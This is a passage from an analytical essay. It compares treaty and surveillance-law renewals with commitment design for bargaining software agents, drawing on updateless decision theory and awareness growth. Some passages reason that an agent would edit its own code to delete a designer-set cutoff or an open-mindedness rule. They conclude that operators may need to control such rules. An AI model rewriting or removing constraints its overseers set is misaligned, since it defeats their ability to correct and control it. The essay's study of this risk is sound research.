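The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but several states without nuclear weapons were unwilling to give up the option of acquiring them forever before seeing how the bargain worked. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for every state that had not given notice. The compromise was a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

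This was a weaker threat than an ordinary sunset clause, because immediate expiry was not among the choices, but it still led the parties to reconsider the treaty seriously. Koremenos uses the treaty as the main case study for her learning model. By 1995 the parties had 25 years of evidence about who complied and who benefited, which was not available in 1968.

At the conference in New York in April and May 1995, the nuclear powers wanted states without nuclear weapons to support extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Those states used this leverage to obtain a stronger review process, a set of disarmament goals that included a treaty banning nuclear tests, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Their leverage was limited because extension required only a majority, and more than 100 states already supported making it indefinite. The conference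 adopted the indefinite extension without a vote on 11 May.

Their leverage then shrank. The parties still meet every five years to review the treaty, but it continues whether or not they agree on anything. States finished negotiating the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) argues that the major nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament for more than 15 years. Further fixed terms might have kept some pressure on them, but each renewal would have put the ban on new nuclear states at risk. The 1995 decision favoured the side that cared most about keeping the treaty in force, in exchange for promises that had no comparable deadline.

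### New START: an end with no successor

The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It took effect on 5 February 2011 for ten years and allowed an extension of up to five more. In 2020 the first Trump administration held back the extension while it pressed for China to join and for limits on more kinds of warheads, but it secured neither. President Biden and President Putin extended the treaty unchanged for five years, two days before it would have ended.

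The extension avoided a gap, but the parties needed a new agreement to continue beyond it. The treaty also weakened before it expired. On-site inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which also ended data exchanges, but said it would still observe the limits. Putin later offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. According to the Arms Control Association, Trump turned the offer down. In the last days of the treaty, Trump promised, "We'll just do a better agreement" (Averre, 2026, *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*).

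New START ended on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported the Kremlin's view that a replacement would need very long negotiations in any case. If so, the two governments would have had to begin negotiating well before the treaty ended to avoid a gap.

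On 19 November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. By early December no negotiations on such limits had begun.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a damaging gap, though it is hard to say how much damage it has done so far. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), an article for Russian state media, reports a Russian diplomat's claim that Washington is ready to return stored warheads to service and refit some aircraft for nuclear weapons. This is Moscow's account, and it describes readiness rather than a build-up. But the legal limits are certainly gone, and each government now has to plan for what the other might do without them.

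As the treaty's end approached, the United States seemed to have the upper hand, because it was willing to let the limits go and Russia was offering to keep them. That willingness has not yet produced a better agreement. Adding a party to a renewal also gives that party a veto, so by asking for China's participation, the United States made its preferred replacement depend on a government that had never been bound by the old treaty and lost nothing directly when it ended. Trump says that, in exchange for halting its build-up, China wants the United States to cut 2,000 weapons. China may have softened a little, since Xi's statement before the summit left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

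### Section 702: frequent renewal and a delayed lapse

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect Americans' communications with those foreigners, and the main dispute is whether the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) should need a warrant to search for them.

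Congress has granted this power for short terms from the beginning. A law passed in August 2007 had a 180-day term and expired in February 2008, five months before Congress passed its replacement, which included Section 702. Every renewal since has set a new end date. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) finds that debate tends to intensify as these dates approach, and that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law.

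The amendments have both restricted and expanded surveillance. In 2024 Congress barred the agencies from collecting messages that merely mention a target, and it tightened the rules for FBI searches. It also widened the range of companies that must cooperate and let the agencies collect information on drug trafficking. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net, 2026) cites FBI figures that show searches for Americans' data falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The 2024 law can't explain the whole drop, because it codified approval procedures that the FBI already used. An approaching end date may have encouraged the FBI to adopt them, but the figures alone don't show whether it did.

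The 2024 renewal lasted two years, and Congress then moved the end date from April to 12 June 2026. On 11 June a further extension needed two thirds of the House and failed to get even a simple majority. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the vote as 198 to 218, with 19 Republicans against. One of them, Thomas Massie, said a warrant requirement was the condition for Republican votes. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support had also collapsed, after Trump chose a loyalist, Bill Pulte, to temporarily lead the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies.

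The power lapsed the next day, but the surveillance continued because the law's transition rules keep existing court orders valid until they expire. The surveillance court had reportedly approved a one-year order in March, so collection can go on until 17 March 2027. After that, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, the government would generally need a separate order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The intelligence agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025, so separate orders could hardly replace the programme.

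The transition rules prevented an immediate gap and delayed the real deadline by nine months, but they may not remove every risk. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports fears that companies would stop handing over data while they challenged their orders in court, though advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. When the 2007 law expired, the surveillance court ruled that similar wording kept existing orders in force.

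Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November midterm elections, and supporters of the current law expect worse terms from the new Congress, which starts in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wants to finish the renewal before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes his warning that early 2027 would bring "a very different 702". One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence act for 2024 set a precedent by moving an earlier end date to April of that year. More than 25 civil society groups object that this would avoid a proper debate. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to include the renewal in the bill.

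Congress has at different times seriously reconsidered Section 702, routinely extended it, and let it formally lapse, though the lapse has not stopped collection so far. The end date most helped opponents of warrantless searches, because they had enough votes to block a renewal but had never had enough to repeal the law. Supporters have responded by trying to control when Congress votes on renewal and what other business is tied to the vote.

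### Which lessons carry over to software agents

Some of these problems come from how legislatures work. A and B don't face elections or run short of debating time, and they don't use ten-year budget estimates to make a policy look cheap. They could review every renewal against a full record of how each had used its share. Kysar's objections about budgets and campaign support therefore have little force here, although the firms behind A and B may have politics of their own. Careless renewal could still happen. An operator tired of approving the same agreement every month might instruct A to accept any renewal on unchanged terms, and the agreement would then in effect renew automatically unless someone stopped it.

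The shift in veto power doesn't depend on who the parties are. If the 60–40 agreement needs both agents' consent to continue, B can demand something in return for its consent, and the more a lapse would hurt A, the more B can demand. A may try to renew early if it expects its position to weaken, much as Himes does. If either agent insists on bringing in a third user of the data centre, that user gets a say over an agreement it was never part of. If the two can extend their agreement only once, they need to start work on a successor before the extension ends.

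The agents can choose in advance what happens after a lapse. If all work stops until they agree again, and neither has capacity elsewhere, the Nash solution is an even split, but a failed negotiation leaves both with nothing. If the data centre instead moves to an even split automatically, B has no reason to accept less than half, so the result is the same without the risk of a shutdown. A could protect its 60% for longer with a transition rule like the one in Section 702, which keeps the old shares in force for some months. B would then count those months as part of the term when deciding whether to sign.

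## Cutoffs that move as the agent learns

A commitment with a fixed end date lasts until that date, whatever the agent learns in the meantime. Suppose A commits to demanding 60% for a year because it doesn't know that B needs at least 45% to run its service. A is then bound to the mistake all year, even if it discovers B's needs in the first week. A's designers could instead tie the commitment to A's knowledge by setting a cutoff, a point in A's reasoning or learning. A chooses its policy from what it knew at that point, and anything it learns later can affect its actions only in ways the policy already allows. If the cutoff moves forward as A gains experience, A eventually replaces a badly chosen policy with a better-informed one.

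### Choosing a policy before thinking it through

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposed a cutoff measured in thinking time. The agent thinks briefly and chooses a policy, then thinks for much longer and uses the results as the policy specifies.

This requires a reasoner whose beliefs improve as it thinks, which ordinary probability theory does not provide. The rules of arithmetic determine whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner would have to be as sure of the answer as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner that hasn't done the calculation is unsure. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities in this situation.

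The method works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. A slow process proves theorems one after another, and good prices move toward the right values before the proofs arrive. No trading strategy that an efficient program could carry out may earn unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner kept paying 30 cents for shares in "this digit is a 7" for ever more distant digits. A trader could keep selling it these shares and profit without limit, since only about one in ten pays out. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents.

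These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider the algorithm impractical. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the prices can be almost anything early on.

Suppose the agent has time for n steps of this reasoning before it must act. Policy selection then works as follows:

1. The agent runs the reasoner for a short time f(n), much less than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log n. With a million steps available and logarithms to base 2, the agent would pause after about 20.
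2. Using the beliefs it has at that point, it estimates how well each of many policies would turn out. A policy here is a program that takes the reasoner's later beliefs as input and returns an action.
3. It selects the policy with the highest estimate. Now and then it picks one at random, so that it can learn how the others perform.
4. It runs the reasoner for the full n steps, feeds the resulting beliefs into the chosen policy and carries out the action.

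If Pₙ are the agent's beliefs after n steps, the agent picks the policy π with the highest expected utility under its beliefs after f(n) steps, then takes the action π(Pₙ).

The agent still learns during the long run, but the short run has already settled what that learning can change. For example, A's short run might select the policy "demand 60% if B can manage on 40%, otherwise demand half, and ignore what B has locked in". During the long run, A learns what B needs and adjusts its demand accordingly. If A also learns that B has locked in 60%, it does not change its demand in response.

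A short first stage can also make a commitment easier to believe. Demski considers a predictor with less computing power than the agent. The predictor puts money in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a smaller sum beside it. The agent can work out in advance whether the box is full. Once it knows, taking the smaller sum as well looks better either way, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. But if the agent chooses its policy using a computation short enough for the predictor to repeat, the predictor can confirm that the agent will leave the smaller sum, and it fills the box. Similarly, B may be unable to follow all of A's thinking over the next year, but it can perhaps rerun A's first 20 steps.

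### Too early or too late

The value of such a commitment depends on f. Demski tests policy selection on counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A being called Omega, which predicts the agent perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has already seen tails gains nothing by paying. But before the flip, a policy of paying is worth (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. The insurance arrangement between A and B has the same structure, since the lucky agent has to hand over capacity after learning it is lucky.

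The coin can be replaced with a distant binary digit of pi, which the agent could in principle calculate. If f(n) steps are too few to calculate the digit, the early reasoner gives each value about an even chance and selects a policy of paying. If they are enough, the early reasoner already knows that the digit is unfavourable and selects a policy of refusing, so the agent has learned the digit before it could commit to paying. A slower-growing f keeps more digits out of reach, but it leaves the choice of policy to a more confused reasoner. Demski accepts this trade-off, since an agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute has to "accept crazier possibilities".

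A faces the same trade-off. If its cutoff is too early, it may lock in 60% before it realizes that B could do the same and that the two demands would exceed 100%. If its cutoff is too late, A has already worked out that B will lock in 60% whatever happens, so its best policy is to settle for 40%. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it works only with a well-chosen f and gives no guidance on choosing one.

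Years later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked in a comment on the post whether an even earlier stage could make the choice. The agent would run the reasoner to f(f(n)) and let those beliefs determine how to use the beliefs at f(n), which would then determine how to use the beliefs at n. If n is a million steps and f is the same logarithm, the earliest stage would last about four steps.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra levels move the trade-off without removing it. Each level gives the agent another chance to avoid using harmful information, but it also gives more control to a selector that has done very little thinking. Adding levels therefore doesn't settle how fast f should grow. Soto also argued that no general solution exists, because an agent could avoid both errors only if it already knew which information it wanted to use. To know that,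 it must either have thought for a long time, and so already taken in the information, or have been lucky enough to start with the right beliefs.

Soto's argument relies on the fact that the same information can both help an agent and expose it. In the commitment race, A can avoid a deadlock by letting its demand depend on B's, but B can then push A's demand down. Which effect matters more depends on what A believes about B, so agents with different starting beliefs will put their cutoffs in different places. Soto would therefore study which kinds of information are usually safe in the environments agents will actually meet. In his reply to Ngo, Demski also preferred to start from human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore.

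The right answer also depends on what the other party takes into account. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging with a biased coin, in which the agent stands to lose $10 or gain $100 and sees some sample flips beforehand. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same samples, the agent should use them and pay as long as it puts the chance of the losing side below 10/11. But if Omega bases its payment on how often the agent would pay across all the samples it might have seen, the agent does best to ignore the samples and always pay. By the same logic, if B adjusts its offers to a usage report that both agents have read, A can safely use the report too. If B set its terms according to A's average behavior across all the reports it might have read, A may do better to disregard the report.

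### One coin, every week

A policy chosen this way can stay in force after it stops being useful. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* concedes that over a series of decisions the "policy is locked-in", with no guarantee that the agent can keep thinking about which policy to follow. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) addresses this by moving the cutoff. (UDT, or updateless decision theory, is the formal theory of updateless agents.)

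The essay begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week, forever. Omega flips a coin once. If it landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 each week. If it landed heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. The odds and the sums never change, so a UDT agent that pays once will pay forever. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish for giving up so much to benefit a world that never existed, and that they would feel this more strongly if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

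Several commenters did not share that intuition, but Demski's other argument doesn't depend on it. An agent that has to learn what kind of world it lives in must start by giving some probability to many strange ones. Demski imagines an agent that at first gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such muggings. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega because of what that policy would earn in the lizard world, however much evidence it has that it is on Earth. A commenter objected that for every world that rewards some behaviour there may be another that punishes it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that all the rewards and punishments would cancel out.

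Demski's remedy is a rule called Eventual Learning. Let Pₜ be the agent's beliefs after updating on everything it has observed up to time t. At time t, the agent follows the policy that looks best under the beliefs P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. The agent therefore takes every observation into account eventually, and a commitment that depends on ignoring an observation lapses at that point. This goes further than letting an agent reconsider only when it discovers a possibility it had never conceived of. Demski uses the rule mainly to show that UDT can refuse to learn, and he doesn't insist that rational agents must follow it.

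Suppose f(t) = t/10, rounded down, and the agent sees the coin land tails in week 1. In weeks 1 to 9, f(t) is 0, so the agent acts on its beliefs from before the flip and pays $100 each time. In week 10, f(t) reaches 1, so the agent takes the flip into account and refuses to pay from then on. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have predicted this behavior and paid out for nine weeks. The table compares this agent with two simpler ones over the first year, without discounting.

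| Policy | Coin landed tails | Coin landed heads | Average before the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | −$5,200 | +$520,000 | +$257,400 |
| Pay in weeks 1 to 9 | −$900 | +$90,000 | +$44,550 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the first year, the agent with the moving cutoff gains on average about 17% of what it would gain by always paying. Its loss on tails stops at $900, while the loss from always paying grows by $100 a week indefinitely. If the agent is right about Omega, the cutoff is a poor bargain. If Omega made up the story about heads, the cutoff saves $4,300 in the first year and more every year after that.

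If a new coin were flipped each week, the agent would keep paying, because this week's flip always comes after the cutoff. Demski wants this result, since the agent should still be able to profit from commitments about things it has not yet seen.

How long a commitment lasts depends on when the agent learns the inconvenient fact. Under f(t) = t/10, a flip seen in week s counts from week 10s, so an agent that sees the coin in week 5 keeps paying through week 49. If f(t) is the base-10 logarithm of t, rounded down, a flip seen in week 5 doesn't count until week 100,000, about 1,900 years later. Requiring f to grow without limit therefore offers little protection by itself.

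### What the lag means for A and B

In the example of A and B, A's commitment lasts as long as the delay between learning something and acting on it. These calculations use the same illustrative model as those for fixed end dates. With a discount rate of 10% a month, B concedes to a demand for 60% if holding out would mean waiting at least 2.23 months. Suppose A learns in month m that B is holding out. With a cutoff of f(t) = t/2, A can respond in month 2m, so B has to wait m months. B can outwait A in the first two months of A's life but should concede from the third month on.

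With f(t) = t/10, B faces a nine-month wait even in the first month, so A's demand is credible from the start. But if both agents have this cutoff and their demands clash, they lose most of the total value, and the later they discover the clash, the longer it takes to correct. If they discover in month 1 that both have locked in 60%, nothing runs for nine months and they lose 59% of the value. If they discover it in month 3, the deadlock lasts 27 months and they lose 93%.

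A constant lag avoids this. The function f(t) = t − 3 also grows without limit, and under it every discovery counts after exactly three months. That delay is long enough to make B concede, and the loss from a clash is 26%. The lag works much like a fixed term, except that the term starts when A learns the relevant fact.

B can also exploit the cutoff by choosing when to reveal things. If A uses f(t) = t/10, each month that B waits to show A its own lock delays A's response by ten months. B therefore has a strong reason to bind itself early and make sure that A sees it, which brings back the commitment race. With a constant lag, each month that B waits delays A's response by only one month.

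### Would the agent remove its own cutoff?

An agent with a moving cutoff is dynamically inconsistent, which means it makes plans it will later refuse to carry out. Demski raises this objection himself, through an imagined critic who adds that such an agent would want to rewrite itself so that it never updates.

The worked example supports the critic's objection. In week 9, the agent still acts on its beliefs from before the flip. Under those beliefs, each further week of paying is worth $4,950, so deleting the cutoff would be worth $212,850 over the remaining 43 weeks of the year. If the agent can edit its own code, it will delete the cutoff just before the cutoff would have freed it. A moving cutoff therefore protects A only if someone else controls f, such as A's operator or the company that runs the data centre.

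In 2024, Demski answered partly that UDT had not been shown to do better, since nobody had proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged. That changed in 2025, when Demski and colleagues proved that a UDT agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy of rewriting itself. The proof assumes a fair environment, in which payoffs depend only on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. They needed considerably stronger assumptions for a UDT agent that chooses one action at a time.

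Demski also answers that an agent regrets its cutoff only if it trusts the beliefs it started with. He imagines designers who want an AI system to use their own starting beliefs but have only narrowed these down to two candidates. They can't tell which is correct, but the system will be able to. If acting on the wrong candidate would be catastrophic, they will want the system to switch to the right one when it finds out, rather than keep giving weight to both. He argues that people are in this position with their own beliefs. The 2025 proofs don't refute this argument. They show that a UDT agent would be content with itself, but an agent with bad starting beliefs could be content too, and Demski and colleagues describe the starting beliefs of an agent with limited time to think as "terrible".

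*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* also sketches a reason to stop paying that is unrelated to the age of the information. Suppose Omega will ask five times, the agent has $500, and its two possible selves, one who saw heads and one who saw tails, bargain to maximise the product of their final wealth, as in the Nash solution. If the agent never pays, each self has $500 and the product is 250,000. If it pays twice, the self who saw heads has $20,500, the self who saw tails has $300, and the product peaks at 6.15 million. If it pays all five times, the self who saw tails has nothing and the product is zero. Demski calls the idea hand-wavy, because the self who saw tails gets nothing out of the deal and has no obvious reason to bargain. But it explains why an agent might agree to a sacrifice a few times without agreeing to it forever.

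Soto was not persuaded that any of this avoids the trade-off, and compared it to having one's cake and eating it. Demski replied that an agent facing many similar decisions can get some of each benefit by paying in some weeks and refusing in others. Soto answered that the agent still faces the trade-off in each individual decision. Both are right, so in practice A can use a moving cutoff to limit how much it stakes on one early belief, but not to decide which belief deserves the stake.

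Another commenter suggests making the cutoff depend on the subject. The agent would stay updateless about physical events such as coin flips but update on what it learns about logic and mathematics. It would keep paying Omega in the coin-flip case but eventually stop paying in the digit-of-pi case. The agent would not need to avoid thinking. However, if A worked out from B's code that B was certain to lock in 60%, A would treat this as a fact about logic and give way, so B would gain from being easy to predict.

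### How often to reconsider

Researchers tested how firmly software agents should stick to their plans long before anyone proposed these cutoffs. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simulated grid on which holes appeared and disappeared. An agent earned points by reaching a hole before it vanished, and its score was the share of all available points that it collected. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time deliberating, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly. This matches the model of the best term for a commitment, if deliberation time is what an agent gives up each time it renews a commitment.

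About a decade later, Schut and Wooldridge let the agent choose its own degree of commitment while running. The agent weighed the likely benefit of further deliberation against the resources it would use, and it outperformed agents whose designers had fixed a policy in advance. But this weighing also uses resources. Cariani (2022), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, objects that earlier rules either suit only one task or demand too much computation. He proposes that an agent should reopen a decision whenever an option incompatible with it looks valuable enough on a measure that takes almost no computation to check.

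B gains if A drops its demand for 60%, whereas nobody in the grid experiments gained by making an agent change its mind. If A follows a rule like Cariani's, B can try to make an offer that scores well on the easily computed measure but is worth little. A reconsideration rule that works well in a changing environment may therefore be too easy to trigger in a negotiation.

A model published in August 2026 does include a partner that responds. Vazquez (2026), in *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents*, simulated pairs of agents that repeatedly choose between a private task and a shared task that needs both of them. An agent that turns up alone for the shared task loses a little. Each agent keeps estimating how often its partner turns up, and older observations fade from the estimate over a period called the memory time. If the estimates fall too far, both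 agents stop turning up and neither has a reason to start again. In one set of 140 runs, 45 pairs ended in this state, and none recovered when left alone.

A pair can escape if one agent commits to turning up for a while regardless of its estimate. Vazquez let agents predict how this would raise their partner's estimate of them and choose how long to commit. They always chose the longest period on offer, because persisting longer has no downside once the partner has come back. The shortest period worth choosing was about 0.74 memory times, however pessimistic the agent was at the start. The partner begins to respond after about 0.35 memory times, and the agent then needs about as long again to recover what it has lost.

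An agent must also look about 1.5 memory times ahead to see the benefit. With a memory time of 200 steps, it must look about 300 steps ahead and persist for at least 148. Agents that looked at most 200 steps ahead rescued 48.5% of collapsed pairs, no more than agents that could commit to only one step at a time. Agents that looked 1,000 steps ahead rescued all of them.

In this model, the minimum length of a commitment depends on how quickly the partner learns, whereas the 2.23-month minimum for A's threat depends on how patient B is. If B's estimate of A's reliability had a memory time of ten months, A would have to keep its side of a broken-down agreement for more than seven months to benefit overall. If B could read the commitment in A's code, B would not need to wait for evidence to build up.

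The agents' preference for the longest commitment suggests that letting A set its own term is risky. Commitments in the model never go out of date, so the agents had no reason to want an end date. A would have no reason either if it failed to foresee that its workload might shrink. The incentives are also the opposite of those in a commitment race, because each agent would have preferred the other to commit first. The agent that committed earned 0.62 to 0.70 per step and its partner earned 0.68 to 0.76, both more than the 0.5 from working alone.

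## Revising a commitment after discovering a new possibility

A cutoff determines which observations may change an agent's policy, but it doesn't help an agent that overlooked a possibility when it chose that policy. Suppose A commits to demanding 60% of the capacity while unsure whether B needs 30%, 40% or 45%. A's policy can include an instruction for each case, so learning what B needs only determines which instruction A follows. But suppose A never considered that B might have committed long ago to rejecting any division that violates B's own standard of fairness. The policy may still specify an action, but A chose it without taking that case into account.

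Coming to consider such a possibility is called awareness growth, and the usual rule for learning can't handle it. Under that rule, an agent that learns a fact E changes its probability for X to P(X and E)/P(E). If A starts out certain that B is one of two types, no evidence can shift any probability to a third. *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, distinguishes two forms of awareness growth. Refinement splits old possibilities into finer ones, as when someone who expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, realises that the language could be easy or difficult. Expansion adds a possibility that the old list left out, such as the film being a drama. A's discovery about B is an expansion.

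A commitment race pushes an agent to commit early, which leaves it less time to think of what might matter. The agent also cannot prepare for a particular discovery. Pettigrew points out in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that an agent considering a specific new possibility is already aware of it.

### Three rules for an agent that discovers something

Macé and colleagues compare three rules for an updateless agent. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps its plan. Opponents can't manipulate it by revealing new possibilities to it, but it may be following a plan that it would never have chosen if it had known more. The plan may also turn out to be unworkable, if the agent discovers that the planned action is impossible.

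When an ex-ante optimal open-minded agent discovers a new possibility, it does what it now thinks it should have committed to at the start. It sets new prior probabilities over everything it can now conceive of, as if nothing had happened yet, and follows the best policy under those priors that is consistent with its past actions. Under Demski's rule of Eventual Learning, an agent takes every observation into account after a delay. An open-minded agent instead responds to new possibilities immediately and never revises its policy because of ordinary observations.

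An unexploitable open-minded agent revises in the same way, unless this would let an opponent profit from having caused the discovery. In that case, it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before the discovery. Suppose A discovers that a heat wave could halve the data centre's power. If B can't gain from A knowing this, A can revise. If B can use the discovery to push A down to 40%, A keeps its original demand.

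### Alice and the crazy predictor

In the game of Chicken, Alice at first knows of only one kind of opponent, a predictor that foresees her policy and makes the best reply to it. She commits to dare no matter what she sees, certain that the predictor will swerve. When the predictor dares instead, she conceives for the first time of a "crazy" predictor, which dares regardless of her policy. Macé and colleagues also use "crazy" for predictors that dare by mistake or because they misjudged Alice. They expect that in realistic cases the overlooked opponent would be one that had committed to an unfamiliar principle of fairness.

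Let p be the prior probability that Alice now thinks she should have given to the crazy type. Always daring gets her −10p on average and swerving gets her −1, the same as when she knew of such an opponent from the start, so she should swerve if p exceeds 1/10.

The probability p is Alice's prior that her opponent is crazy, before she takes its dare into account. Suppose p is 5%. When her opponent dares, open-minded Alice still drives straight, knowing that she will crash. A normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved, so this opponent must be crazy. She accepts the crash because the same policy wins against normal predictors, which make up 95% of her prior. An agent that treated the dare as ordinary evidence would swerve however small p was, so any normal predictor could exploit it by daring.

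The table shows Alice's payoffs under each rule when p is 20%.

| Rule | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Ex-ante optimal open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unexploitable open-minded | 0 | −10 | −2 |

The ex-ante optimal Alice loses 1 to a normal predictor because the predictor foresees how she will respond to discovering the crazy type. If it expects her to dare even after the discovery, it swerves, and she never thinks of the crazy type. If it expects her to swerve after the discovery, it deliberately dares. This makes her think of the crazy type and swerve, so the predictor gets 0 instead of −1.

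The same calculation works for the data centre if the locks are permanent. If A holds out for 60% whatever it discovers, it gets 60% from a B that foresees this and nothing from a B that has locked in 60% regardless. If A yields on discovering that the second type of B could exist, it gets 40% from either type, because a B that foresees the yielding will lock in 60% too. A should yield if its revised prior for the second type exceeds one third. This threshold is higher than Alice's because a deadlock is less bad for A, relative to giving way, than a crash is for her.

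### Why Alice cannot have both protections

Alice can't tell which kind of predictor has dared, so she has to respond to both in the same way. A policy of swerving lowers her payoff by 1 against a normal predictor and raises it by 9 against a crazy one. Swerving is therefore her best policy when p, the probability that the predictor is crazy, exceeds 1/10, even though a normal predictor can exploit it. If she refuses to be exploited, she forgoes the gain against a crazy predictor, however likely that type is. At p = 90%, her average payoff is then −9, compared with −1 if she swerves.

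Macé and colleagues prefer the ex-ante optimal rule for this reason. They think the unexploitable version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. An Alice who had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, with the same p, would have chosen the same policy and lost the same amount to normal predictors, which also supports their case. By that standard, being open-minded makes her no more vulnerable than being fully informed.

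A critic can answer that opponents influence what Alice becomes aware of, and therefore her p. If two open-minded agents face each other, each has a reason to commit to something outlandish first, so that the other has to include it in its prior. That looks very much like the original commitment race. The defence can partly reply that this tactic works only with possibilities the target hasn't yet thought of. Once Alice knows about crazy predictors, one more dare changes nothing, since she doesn't treat it as evidence. The tactic also fails if her new p is below the threshold, and an opponent that misjudged her p crashes. But agents that commit early have thought of very little, so they are the easiest to surprise.

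An opponent can also gain an advantage by choosing which true possibilities to mention. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who doesn't know all the costs a supplier might have. The supplier can tell her about further possibilities before she makes an offer. If she has overlooked only high costs, every high-cost supplier tells her, because she would otherwise offer nothing it could accept. If she has overlooked only low costs, no supplier tells her, because the news would make all of them look worse. By the same logic, B would mention that some services can't run on less than 45% of the capacity, but not that others can run on 25%. Everything B told A could be true and worth knowing, but A's picture of the possibilities would still be skewed in B's favour.

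An open-minded agent may also want to stop being open-minded. Macé and colleagues think this would happen only if open-mindedness takes more computation, the agent expects it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse, or others treat a closed-minded agent better. The last condition is likely to hold in a commitment race, where rivals can simulate a fixed policy more easily, so it makes a stronger threat. As with a moving cutoff, A's operator may therefore have to prevent A from deleting the rule.

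### Where the new prior comes from

Whether Alice swerves depends entirely on p, and Macé and colleagues take the method for setting it as given. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø (2010) derived from assumptions about choice in *Reverse Bayesianism*. In their model, a state of the world specifies the outcome that each available action would have. Two actions with two possible outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number of states to nine, while discovering a third action raises it to eight by splitting each old state in two. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how the agent ranks options that differ only in the old states. This assumption, the standard axioms of expected utility and a stable attitude to risk together imply that the old states keep their relative probabilities.

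Suppose A thinks there is a 75% chance that B will concede at once and a 25% chance that B will wait for A's lock to expire. A then discovers that B might be immovable. If A gives this new possibility 20%, the chance that B concedes falls to 60% and the chance that B waits falls to 20%, so their ratio is still three to one.

The theory doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't specify an agent's first probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help Alice, whose decision depends entirely on the missing number. She had considered only one type of predictor, so she has no ratio to preserve and can set p at 1% or at 90% without breaking the rule.

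People seem to revise their beliefs roughly in this way. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with unforeseen events, which found no systematic deviation from reverse Bayesianism. An earlier version of the paper also reports that participants didn't seem to expect an unknown event when they could not reasonably have foreseen one.

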